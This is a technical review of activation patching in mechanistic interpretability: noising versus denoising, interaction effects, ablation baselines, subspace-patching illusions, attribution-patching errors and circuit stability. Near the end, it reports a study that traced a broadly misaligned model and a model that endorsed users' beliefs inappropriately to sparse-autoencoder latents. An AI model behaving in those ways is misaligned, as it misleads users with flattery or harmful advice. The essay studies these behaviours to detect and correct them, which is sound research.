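Using factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", Zhang and Nanda restored several neighboring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at once and compared the joint effect with the sum of the single-layer effects. Measured by probability, the joint effect peaked 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as the sum. The use of probability may explain part of this gap, but the joint effect was typically at least 20% higher with other measures too, so the layers probably do interact.

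With only two possible answers, a higher logit difference always means a higher probability, so the two measures agree on the sign of a patch's effect for any one prompt. With a third answer, they can disagree. Let the logits be 2 for "Mary", 0 for "John" and 2 for "them", and suppose a patch adds 0.5 to "Mary" and 2 to "them". The logit difference between the names rises from 2 to 2.5, but the probability of "Mary" falls from 0.47 to 0.18 because the patch raises "them" more than "Mary". Reporting each logit separately makes this visible.

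Probability cannot fall below zero, so using it as the measure can hide components that work against a behavior, and it hides more when the corruption is stronger. It hid head 11.10 after a name swap. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the correct name's probability fell to about 0.0005, and denoising measured by probability detected neither 10.7 nor 11.10. A researcher should check how far the measure could have fallen before concluding that no component works against a behavior.

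### The replacement value

The choice of reference value can reverse the sign of a component's measured effect even when the model's components don't interact. Suppose a component adds its activation directly to the logit difference. The activation is 3 on the clean prompt, 1 on the corrupted prompt and 4 on average over the dataset.

| Replacement | New activation | Effect (clean minus patched) |
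|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | +3 |
| Resample ablation | 1 | +2 |
| Mean ablation | 4 | −1 |

All three results are correct. The component raises the logit difference compared with an output of zero or with its output on the corrupted prompt, but by less than it does on an average prompt. A claim that it "supports" the answer is incomplete unless the researcher states the baseline.

The replacement value also determines which information the experiment removes. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this with a small compiled model that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection in this model carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information and breaks the model, whereas resample ablation, which substitutes the value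 from another input, preserves it and changes nothing. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit only if tracking position counts as part of the task. Three automated circuit-finding methods had seemed to make mistakes on two such models because researchers had defined the correct circuits by zero ablation, while the methods used resample ablation. When the same type of ablation was used for both, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

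Wang and colleagues found that the IOI circuit reproduces 87% of the full model's logit difference when everything outside it is mean-ablated. Miller and colleagues varied three choices: whether to ablate whole heads or only the connections between them, whether to use mean or resample ablation, and whether to ablate components at every token or only at tokens where the circuit does not use them. The scores ranged from below 0%, where the circuit prefers the wrong name, to above 100%. Ablating connections at specific tokens, which best matches the original description of the circuit, gave a median score well over 100%.

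Smaller choices also affected the score, which rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the mean and was higher when the repeated name came first. Scores varied even more across individual prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, probably because they were divided by a logit difference close to zero.

### Why swapping the names hides interaction

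On the IOI task, INT is nearly zero when the corrupted sentence only swaps the two names. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the prompts, but the symmetry of the swap would make the average INT zero even if the prompts produced very different activations.

Changing "John gave a drink to" into "Mary gave a drink to" produces another ordinary IOI sentence, whose right answer is "John". Now let the two sentences trade places, and reverse the measure as well, so that it is the logit for "John" minus the logit for "Mary". The old denoising run becomes the new noising run, and the effects change as follows:

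- new TIE = −Y(a') + Y(a', M(a)) = old PIE
- new PIE = −Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a) = old TIE
- new INT = new TIE − new PIE = −(old INT)

If the dataset contains both orders of each pair equally often, each component's average TIE equals its average PIE and its average INT is zero, however strongly it interacts on each pair. In such a dataset, a component like head 9.6 could not show opposite average signs under noising and denoising. The high agreement between the two rankings is therefore poor evidence that interaction is small. Averaging the absolute value of INT over pairs would show whether interaction is absent or only cancels out.

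The choice of which names to change also affects the results. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John", denoising with logit difference detected at most one of the three name movers. When they corrupted the two names in the first clause, almost every combination of method and measure detected all three. Trying at least two corrupted prompts that remove different information is a reasonable check. If a component's effect has a different sign in each, the component may be playing different roles in different parts of the task.

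Adding Gaussian noise to the input is riskier because it can disrupt the mechanism under study. The name mover heads normally put 58% of their attention on the correct name. With noise on the second "John", they put 26% on the correct name and 21% on the wrong one. Restoring the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads fully recovered the logit difference after a name swap, but only about half of it after noise. Checking the attention patterns shows whether the heads are still working normally.

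### A patch that switches on a silent route

Subspace patching replaces only the part of a component's activation that lies along a chosen direction, to test whether that direction carries some piece of information. One popular method, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to learn a direction along which patching changes the output as intended.

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, argue that such a patch can work by activating a route that the model does not normally use. A tiny linear network shows how. It has three hidden units and copies its input x to its output:

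- Unit 1 equals x, but has an output weight of 0.
- Unit 2 is always 0, but has an output weight of 2.
- Unit 3 equals x and has an output weight of 1, so it does all the work.

For an input of 1 the hidden state is (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 5 it is (5, 0, 5). Now patch from the second input into the first along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2:

1. The two states differ by (4, 0, 4).
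2. The part of this difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding it to the original state gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The output is the same as if the patch had replaced the information the network uses, yet unit 3 still has its old value. Unit 1 supplied the difference between the inputs, and unit 2 supplied the influence on the output. Patching either unit alone does not change the output.

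Patching everything except this direction adds (2, −2, 4), which leaves the output at 1. The remainder therefore appears to have no effect, even though it includes the unit that produces the entire change in output. If unit 2 had an output weight of 3, patching the direction would raise the output by 6 and patching the remainder would lower it by 2, so the measured effect of the remainder would have the wrong sign. The two effects would still add up to the correct total of 4, so additivity does not rule out this error.

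Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used pairs of IOI sentences that differed in which name came first, and tried to transfer this information so that the model would choose the wrong name. A successful patch lowers the logit difference:

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the layer 8 MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
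| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The "disconnected part" is the part of the direction that does not affect the MLP's output, like unit 1 in the example. For the residual stream, it is the part that does not affect where the name movers attend. In the MLP, patching the learned direction and patching the whole activation have effects of opposite sign, and removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the direction's effect. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which is strong evidence that a learned direction can be effective in a layer that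 does not store the information. The residual-stream direction passes the same checks.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They regard it as a fact about the geometry of activations, and argue that a correct direction can fail the test that removes its disconnected part. In the three-unit network, the direction of unit 3 is correct by construction, but it overlaps with directions that have no effect on the output, such as one that lowers unit 2 by 1 and raises unit 3 by 2. Removing that overlap leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this shorter vector keeps only 20% of the original effect.

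That figure depends on the vector's length. Subspace patching normally uses a vector of length 1, and after rescaling to that length, the correct direction keeps 100% of its effect. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, which is wrong for this example. But the misleading direction also keeps 100% after rescaling, and 40% without it. The test can't distinguish the two directions properly with or without rescaling, so the reply's main point about the example still holds. The example is unusually unfavorable to the test because the network has one output and only one direction can affect it, whereas an MLP in GPT-2 small writes to 768 dimensions.

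The reply's objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on that same pair, so a direction could succeed without generalizing to other pairs. But neither objection explains the opposite signs in the MLP.

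The disagreement is partly about the purpose of patching. Whether a direction is normally active may not matter to someone who wants to control the model, but it should matter to someone who claims that the model *uses* the direction. Anyone making that claim should compare patching the direction with patching the whole component. Makelov and colleagues also recommend working in the residual stream between layers, where no information can bypass the patch.

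A newer check is to freeze the attention weights during patching. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching a whole state then keeps 90% of its effect, whereas much of the misleading part of a learned direction's effect comes from changes in those weights. A token with a small attention weight α becomes important only when its attention score rises by about log(1/α), which is 4.6 for a weight of 0.01. A learned direction can cause a rise that large even if swapping the whole state does not.

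### Combinations that never occur naturally

The problem also arises when patching single coordinates rather than learned directions. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that exchanging single coordinates between natural activations will eventually produce an unnatural one, unless the natural activations fill a box aligned with the coordinate axes. For example, if they fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

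Ordinary noising has a version of this problem. The value that replaces head 9.6's output is one the head normally produces, but the rest of the residual stream comes from another sentence, and perhaps no single sentence produces both.

An unnatural state can be harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but Grant and colleagues also constructed a network in which it affects the decision. The network assigns inputs to class A or class B, and one of its units stays silent on every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B state changes the decision to A, as intended. But for one of the two kinds of class B input, the decision changes only because the patch activates the silent unit. In an extended version of the network, the same patch produces A in some contexts and, in others, a third class, C, that would not normally appear there.

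Checking for units that are active only in patched runs would catch this. Grant and colleagues also trained DAS to keep its patched states closer to natural ones. When the added training term had a small weight, this reduced the differences without reducing accuracy. They caution that smaller differences make hidden routes less likely but don't rule them out.

For the same reason, the sign of an effect can depend on the size of the intervention. If an output changes by 2t − t² when a researcher adds t units of a feature, adding one unit raises the output by 1 and adding three lowers it by 3. Grant and colleagues note that some experiments multiply features by up to 15. This is closer to steering (pushing a model's behavior by adding or amplifying a direction) than to patching in a value from another run, and the effect may not have the same sign as that of an ordinary patch. Researchers can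 check whether the sign is stable by testing several sizes, including some within the natural range, as in the dose experiments on self-repair.

### Variation between samples

Even with every setting fixed, the estimate depends on which prompts the researcher used. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean. If the effects are roughly normally distributed, about 2% of inputs would have an effect with the opposite sign to the mean. For faster, gradient-based estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so by the same assumption at least 16% of inputs would have the opposite sign.

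Averaging over prompts fixes much of this. If the standard deviation across prompts equals the mean effect, 100 independent prompts give a 95% confidence interval of about ±20% of the mean, which is enough to establish the sign of the average. Small effects remain uncertain, and they often determine which connections are included in a circuit.

Méloux and colleagues drew 100 resampled datasets and searched for a circuit in each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks. They tentatively suggest reporting a circuit as stable only if the overlap is above 0.8.

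Changing the search method could matter even more. On the IOI task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one method's circuit had an overlap of only 0.07 with the most typical circuit. But those circuits contained 3 to 12 connections, and their predictions differed from the full model's on at least 69% of inputs. This is good evidence that the search was unreliable in this case, but weaker evidence about circuits that reproduce the model's behavior well.

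### Estimating a patch from its slope

Patching every component of a large model separately takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use attribution patching instead. This method estimates each patch's effect by multiplying the planned change in the activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes for a very small change in that activation. One backward pass gives the gradient for every component, but the estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate all the way to the replacement value.

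Attribution patching can give the wrong sign when the output curves as the activation changes. Let t run from 0 at the original activation to 1 at the replacement, and suppose the output changes by 2t − 3t². The slope at the start is 2, so attribution patching predicts an increase of 2, but the actual patch lowers the output by 1. This error comes from curvature along the component's own path. INT comes from curvature between the component and its bypass, so a component with no INT can still have a badly wrong estimate.

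*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error into a main term that depends on this curvature and a smaller remainder. Calculating the main term takes one extra step. In the example it is −3, which corrects the estimate from 2 to −1. Averaging the slopes at the two ends, 2 and −4, also gives −1. That average is exact only for simple curves like this one, but slopes with opposite signs are still a useful warning that the estimate may have the wrong sign.

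Real models show errors of this kind. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with actual patching on models that control robots. In one of these models, π0.5, attribution patching predicted that one type of input change would have the largest positive effect of any type, but actual patching showed a negative effect. Across that model, the two methods' scores had a correlation of only 0.09.

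In other cases the estimate has the right sign but the wrong size. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that the method overestimated effects by about a factor of two, and that its scores explained only 27% of the variance in the exact ones. Attention causes underestimates instead. If a token has 99% of a head's attention, a small change in its score barely changes that share, so the gradient is nearly zero. Lowering the score by 10 would cut the token's attention to below 1%, but the gradient predicts a fall of only about 10 percentage points. *AtP* (2024) reduces these underestimates by calculating the change in attention exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model.

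Adding prompts doesn't remove a consistent error in attribution patching, but a few exact patches can reveal it. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many components' errors on a given prompt have the same sign, so measuring a few components exactly helps correct the estimates for the others. On single prompts, this reduced the error by up to 26%. Over many prompts about facts, learned corrections reduced the error in the average effects by 75% to 79%. These percentages describe the size of the error, and a corrected estimate could still have the wrong sign. Researchers should therefore measure a reversal with exact patches before reporting it, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues did for head 9.6.

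## Which patching results support which claims about mechanism

When exact patches confirm a reversal, so that replacing component X's activation strengthens the behavior, researchers usually conclude that X inhibits the behavior. That conclusion depends on six further premises, any of which can be false even if the researchers computed the effect correctly.

### From "removing X helps" to "X inhibits"

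| Premise | Rival explanation | Measurement that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| A higher score means a stronger behavior | The patch raised a third answer even more, or damaged the model in a way that hurts the wrong answer | Each answer's logit separately, and a second output measure |
| The change comes from losing X's normal value | The replacement value itself favors the answer, or puts the model in an unnatural state | A second source of replacement values, and patches of several sizes |
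| X's effect is the same whatever the rest of the model is doing | X helps in one context and hurts in another | Denoising as well as noising, and noising X again with likely partners removed |
| The change comes from what X writes | Later components respond to the loss of X, and their response outweighs X's own contribution | Path patching from X to the output, and noising X with later components held at their clean outputs |
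| The average effect holds for individual inputs | X helps on some inputs and hurts on others | The effect on each input, grouped by a feature fixed in advance |
| Opposing this behavior is X's general function | X does something useful elsewhere that happens to hurt here | X's weights, and its effect on ordinary text |

The inference fails for head 9.6, which also helps when restored and seems to write in favor of the right name, because the premises about context and later components do not hold. The result supports only the narrower claim that replacing 9.6's output with its value from a three-name sentence helps the right name on average when the rest of GPT-2 small runs on the clean sentence.

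The evidence that head 10.7 lowers the right name's score is much stronger, because its effect is negative in both experiments and its weights also suggest this. Vaidvanathan and colleagues' confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.92 around the head's mean TIE of −1.25. If the effects are roughly normally distributed, noising 10.7 therefore helps on about nine sentence pairs in ten. But the head stops hurting once the name movers are removed, and it is useful on ordinary text. The evidence therefore supports the claim that 10.7 lowers the right name's score on IOI sentences while the name movers are working, but not that its function is to inhibit right answers.

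Denoising is the natural first check because it takes only one more patched run per component and would have exposed the mistake about head 9.6. But it tests only one other context, and would not have shown that head 10.7 depends on the name movers.

### Matching claims to evidence

Other claims about mechanism need other experiments:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
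| The clean run depends on X | A TIE clearly different from zero | Whether X's own output or a later response causes the change |
| X's clean value has an effect by itself | A PIE clearly different from zero | Whether the model relies on that value in the clean run |
| X writes against the answer | A negative effect along the direct path, and weights that lower the answer's logit | Whether X hurts once later components respond |
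| X backs up Z | X contributes little while Z works and more once Z is removed | Whether X backs up anything else |
| This set is the whole mechanism | The set alone reproduces the behavior, and no further component changes the result when patched jointly with it | Whether a different set would pass the same tests |
| X has this role on all such inputs | The same sign on nearly every input in a new sample | Other kinds of input |
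| Changing X will control the behavior | Steering or editing X, scored on new inputs | Whether the model normally uses X this way |

In the first two rows, a zero effect is weaker evidence that a component is uninvolved than it seems, because patching one component at a time fails to detect the inputs to an OR gate when noising and the inputs to an AND gate when denoising.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims using Pearl's hierarchy, which rises from associations to the effects of interventions to counterfactuals (what would have happened on this very input). In their view, patching supports claims about how an edit changes an output measure on average over a set of prompts. Calling a component necessary is a counterfactual claim, which needs more evidence. They compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with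 the methods behind them and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method allows. Typical wording in these claims included "encodes" and "the circuit".

Joshi and colleagues' caution about wording seems right, but necessity is easier to test in a network than in medicine, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with X replaced and observe exactly what the output would have been. The difficulty is deciding what "without X" means, including which value replaces X's and whether later components may respond. Joshi and colleagues also require papers to state what the experiment holds fixed. Once a paper does so, noising on a single prompt shows whether X was necessary for that prompt.

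Claims about a whole mechanism are harder to establish. Denoising a set of components can fully restore the behavior even if the set is only one stage of the mechanism. Restoring the S-inhibition heads fully recovered the logit difference after a name swap, but their clean activations already carried information from earlier heads, and the name mover heads still had to use their output. Noising everything outside the set is a better test because it disrupts any earlier or later stages the researcher left out.

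Removing a set of components is informative only when compared with a baseline, since removing enough of any model will break it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares removing each circuit with removing a random set from outside it that has the same number of components and the same mix of component types. The mix matters because, for example, removing a set made mostly of MLPs might do more damage than removing an equally large set of attention heads, for reasons unrelated to the task.

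Even a set that passes these tests may not be the only one. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the neuron groups that a typical study would report, in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high. Zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. "A circuit for this task" is therefore usually a safer description than "the circuit", and the claim should name the ablation method.

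Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want papers to list the assumptions that connect a result to a causal claim. For activation patching they name three: the patched components account for all the causal routes, the patch does not activate a dormant parallel route, and the metric reflects the property of interest. A useful fourth assumption would be that the component's effect does not depend on the state of the rest of the model. This assumption fails for 9.6.

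None of the ten audited papers had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. A second audit found no such section in 30 papers, but this adds little evidence because its coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would not show a section of the main text.

### What each ranking leaves out

Most studies rank components by one kind of patching score and keep the highest-scoring ones. Choosing TIE or PIE can change the ranking by an amount that depends on the task and the model. The rank correlation between the two scores is 0.996 on subject-verb agreement, 0.509 on IOI with three replaced names, and 0.15 on IOI in GPT-2 medium.

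The IOI circuit makes it possible to check which heads go missing. Suppose a researcher keeps the 26 highest-scoring heads, the same number as in the circuit. The ranks that Vaidvanathan and colleagues report give:

| Score | Circuit heads found | Circuit heads missed |
|---|---|---|
| TIE (noising) | 19 of 26 | Name mover 9.6; backups 9.0, 10.2, 11.2 and 11.9; negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 |
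| PIE (denoising) | 14 of 26 | S-inhibition head 8.6; all duplicate-token and previous-token heads; induction heads 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9; backup 11.2; negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 |

The largest disagreements between the TIE and PIE rankings involve important heads. Head 8.6 ranks 1st by TIE but 133rd by PIE, while head 9.6 ranks 142nd by TIE but 2nd by PIE. The backup head 9.0, which resembles a name mover, ranks 128th by TIE but 12th by PIE.

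Keeping every head that is in the top 26 by either score finds 23 of the circuit's heads, but also includes up to 19 heads from outside it. The three missing heads, 11.2, 10.7 and 11.10, have negative effects in both experiments, so no ranking by signed score would keep them.

Ranking heads by the absolute value of the TIE would put 10.7 first, 11.10 sixth, 9.6 ninth and 11.2 fourteenth. All four would then be selected, but only the PIE would distinguish 9.6 from the other three, which oppose the right name in both experiments. A selection by absolute score should therefore report the sign of both effects for each component.

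The choice between signed and absolute scores also depends on the circuit's purpose. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which selects connections by absolute score, notes that signed scores would produce a better-performing circuit but would discard components that matter because they lower performance. A small circuit meant to perform the task can omit these components, but they are needed to describe how the model behaves, including its mistakes and limited confidence.

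Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, found that ranking connections by absolute score can select too many harmful ones. They reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the connections with the highest positive scores and filled the rest by absolute score. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this reduced the circuit's distance from the full model from 0.041 to 0.022, but it helped in only three of six combinations of model and task. Some signs were also unreliable. Across ten samples of the data, 9.1% of connections in GPT-2 small on IOI scored positive in some samples and negative in others.

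Nikankin and colleagues also tried an algorithm that finds the circuit with the highest total score for a given size. It raised the totals considerably, but the circuits were hardly more faithful. They suspect that the scores were inaccurate, because they used a gradient-based estimate. Interaction is another likely reason, since even exact scores do not sum to the effect of the whole set, so the set with the highest total need not be the best circuit.

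### Causes that single patches miss

Philosophers have long known that testing causes one at a time can miss some of them. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies two of their problem cases to neural networks.

An effect is overdetermined when several causes are active at once and each is sufficient to produce it. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. If we test for causes by removing one rock at a time, neither rock counts as a cause, because the bottle still breaks. Similarly, a network might have one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, and either could be enough to fully activate a third neuron that predicts country names. On text with both kinds of term, removing just one detector would have almost no effect.

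In preemption, one cause prevents another from acting. For example, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle before Billy's rock reaches it, but Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown. Backup heads are the usual example in language models.

A toy example shows which experiments detect overdetermination and which detect preemption. Suppose components A and B both receive a signal that is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. In the overdetermined version, both pass the signal on, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is active. In the preemption version, B passes the signal on only when A is inactive.

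| | TIE of A | TIE of B | PIE of A | PIE of B | TIE of B with A already noised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preemption | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Noising finds neither component in either version. Denoising finds both in the overdetermined version, but it misses B in the preemption version because B's clean activation is zero and inserting a zero changes nothing. So running both experiments, which is common advice for finding redundant components, still misses a backup that is completely inactive in the clean run. Mueller suggests also injecting high activations into inactive components, which would activate B here.

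Simple ablation finds the preempting cause, A, only if the backup is imperfect. Here B replaces A completely, so removing A leaves the output at 1, and Mueller's claim that simple ablation would find A does not hold. Real backups usually compensate only in part, so single ablations often do find the primary component.

*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) proposes holding the backup fixed while patching the primary component. This works in the preemption model, where noising A with B held at 0 lowers the output to 0. It would not work in the overdetermined model if B were held at its clean value of 1, so the researcher has to patch A and B together in that model.

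In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and thought that the effects of parallel causes usually add up, so each cause can still be detected. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) has since reported a possible case in language models with logical operations built into their layers. Removing a single unit changed next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a unit of log-probability), while removing a whole block did more damage than the summed effects of removing its units individually. This is good evidence of redundancy, but it is consistent with preemption as well as overdetermination.

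Patching combinations would catch both, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, every prompt needs:

| Sets of heads | Patched runs |
|---|---|
| Single heads | 144 |
| Pairs | 10,296 |
| Triples | 487,344 |
| All possible sets | About 2 × 10⁴³ |

A greedy search, which adds the most useful component at each step, takes much less compute, and Mueller considers it a reasonable compromise. But under noising, neither member of an overdetermined pair has an effect until the other is removed, so the search has no basis for adding either one first. Conditional co-ablation avoids this problem if the researcher already knows which components to remove first.

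In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoid the search by comparing a circuit found by noising with one found by denoising. They label connections that only noising finds as parts of AND gates, those that only denoising finds as parts of OR gates, and those that both find as parts of "ADDER" gates, whose inputs add up. This takes roughly twice as much computation as running one method.

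They also prove why a small, faithful circuit can be incomplete when the full circuit is made of these gates. Reproducing the output takes only one input to each OR gate, so a search for the smallest circuit will drop the other inputs. But their claim that any circuit consists of these three gates is too strong. Head 9.6 would count as part of an ADDER by the size of its effects, and as part of an OR by its signed effects. Neither gate describes a component that helps in one context and hurts in the other.

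Tracing a mechanism link by link can show that X changes Y and that Y changes the output without establishing that X changes the output. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, yet the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Establishing that X changes the output requires patching X and measuring the final output.

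Weak effects on the output can still matter for understanding. In Pythia-70M, an earlier study found a feature that helps continue numbered lists, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller measured effects on the feature's own activation instead of the model's output, and found earlier features that detect numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences.

### Whether to remove interaction

These problems make it tempting to remove interaction from the scores. A modular description gives each component a job that stays the same whatever the other components do, so it can predict what will happen when someone edits the model. A score that changes with context cannot do that. Vaidvanathan and colleagues accept that anyone who wants a truly modular description has to explain and control for interaction. The ways of doing so all have drawbacks:

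- Ranking by PIE alone misses 12 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit. It also does not free the score from context, since it fixes the context to the corrupted input.
- Using more similar prompts reduces interaction but can hide the heads that respond to the larger difference.
- Treating interacting components as one unit moves the interaction inside the unit, where the description no longer shows it. In the extreme case, a researcher patches the whole residual stream at every token. Nothing bypasses it, so INT is exactly zero, but the patch only reproduces the other run and reveals nothing about the parts.
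- Searching all combinations would work, but not for a model of realistic size.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prefer to keep interaction as evidence, as Ikram and VanderWeele argued for medicine. In the IOI circuit, heads with the same role usually have an INT of the same sign, which is negative for the name movers and positive for the S-inhibition, induction, duplicate-token and previous-token heads. Researchers could use such patterns to decide which combinations to patch.

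It is uncertain how well this would work elsewhere. The roles of the IOI heads were already known, so the study shows that INT fits an existing explanation but doesn't show that a researcher could have found that explanation from INT. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also expect INT to be hard to interpret in models where each function is spread over many components.

Keeping interactions in the description of a mechanism still seems better, mainly because no computationally practical method actually removes them. The description can still be modular, since a component's role can include the conditions under which it acts. For example, "head 10.7 lowers the logit of a name that earlier heads are predicting" is a description of this kind, and this kind held up better for that head than a fixed negative score.

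### Whether attributions predict steering and editing

An independent test of a causal score is whether it predicts what happens when someone deliberately changes the model's behavior. OpenAI researchers ran such a test on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few directions, called latents, from a very large set. Their autoencoders typically have about 2 million latents, too many to patch separately, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimated each latent's effect from a gradient:

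attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the latent's direction, a is the model's activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on a particular answer. The result estimates how much less likely that answer would become if the activation along d were set to its average. The selected latents were the 100 with the largest average difference in this estimate between two answers to the same prompt, one with the unwanted behavior and one without.

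Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied two models with unwanted behavior. One had been trained to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly, and the other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. For each, they suppressed each selected latent in the model with the problem and added it to a separate model without the problem, which is similar in purpose to noising and denoising. They compared latents chosen by attribution with 100 latents chosen because their activations differed most between the models with and without the problem. More of the latents chosen by attribution changed the behavior, and their average effect was larger.

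This is good evidence that attribution produces a useful shortlist. It doesn't show how well the score predicts the size of an effect, or how many effective latents the shortlist missed. Steering also doesn't show what a latent represents. The same latent ranked first in both cases, and adding it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. It is most active on heated political writing, so it probably represents a provocative tone rather than misalignment or undesirable validation.

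Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, checked size and sign separately, and the scores that predicted one did not predict the other. They trained a simple classifier to detect the sentiment of movie reviews from autoencoder latents in GPT-2 small, and scored 116 latents by their contribution to its decision. They then steered with each latent and measured GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful":

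| Score | Correlation with size of steering effect | Correlation with signed steering effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution (SHAP) | 0.26 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| The classifier's weight on the latent | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.41 |

For a more complex classifier, attribution methods agreed with each other fairly well (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80), but none predicted the sign, so agreement between methods is weak evidence that a sign is correct. Some of the failure may come from the design, because the attributions explain the classifier's decision while steering changes GPT-2's own output. The OpenAI study used the model's own loss, which should make its scores more relevant to steering.

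Knowing where a model makes a decision can also be a poor guide to whether a researcher can change it. Mueller cites a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, in which causal tracing did not identify the best places to edit a model's parameters. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, found a similar gap for steering. They studied mathematical solutions that went wrong because the model wrote a minus instead of a plus, or the reverse. For each error, they found the layer where the model favored the written sign most strongly. They then subtracted a "minus" direction at selected late layers and counted how many minus signs in the faulty solutions changed to plus:

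| Model | Determinant errors decided in the last quarter of layers | Signs changed, determinants | Signs changed, integrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 39% | 54% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 28% | 37% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 81% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 76% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 3% | 4% |

Phi clearly shows that a well-located decision can still be hard to change. The five models are weaker evidence on whether location predicts steering in general, because the decision came late in all of them.

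Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the type of mechanism is a better predictor: layers that always push toward a minus are easy to steer, while layers that amplify whichever sign is already favored are hard to steer. Their own results fit this poorly. Llama's main late layer is a pure amplifier and Qwen's pushes toward a minus, yet Llama was easier to steer on both tasks. Phi's confidence more simply explains much of why it was hard to steer. On determinant errors, its median lead for the written sign was 17.8 logits, and removing the fifteen layers that contributed most reduced the lead by only 1.34. Confidence does not explain all of the difficulty, since adjusting the steering strength to each case still changed only about half of the signs.

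At its strongest, the steering corrected 33 wrong signs in Llama's faulty determinant solutions, but it also turned 131 of 138 correct minus signs into plus signs and left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged. The direction therefore controls whether Llama writes a minus sign, regardless of whether that sign is correct.
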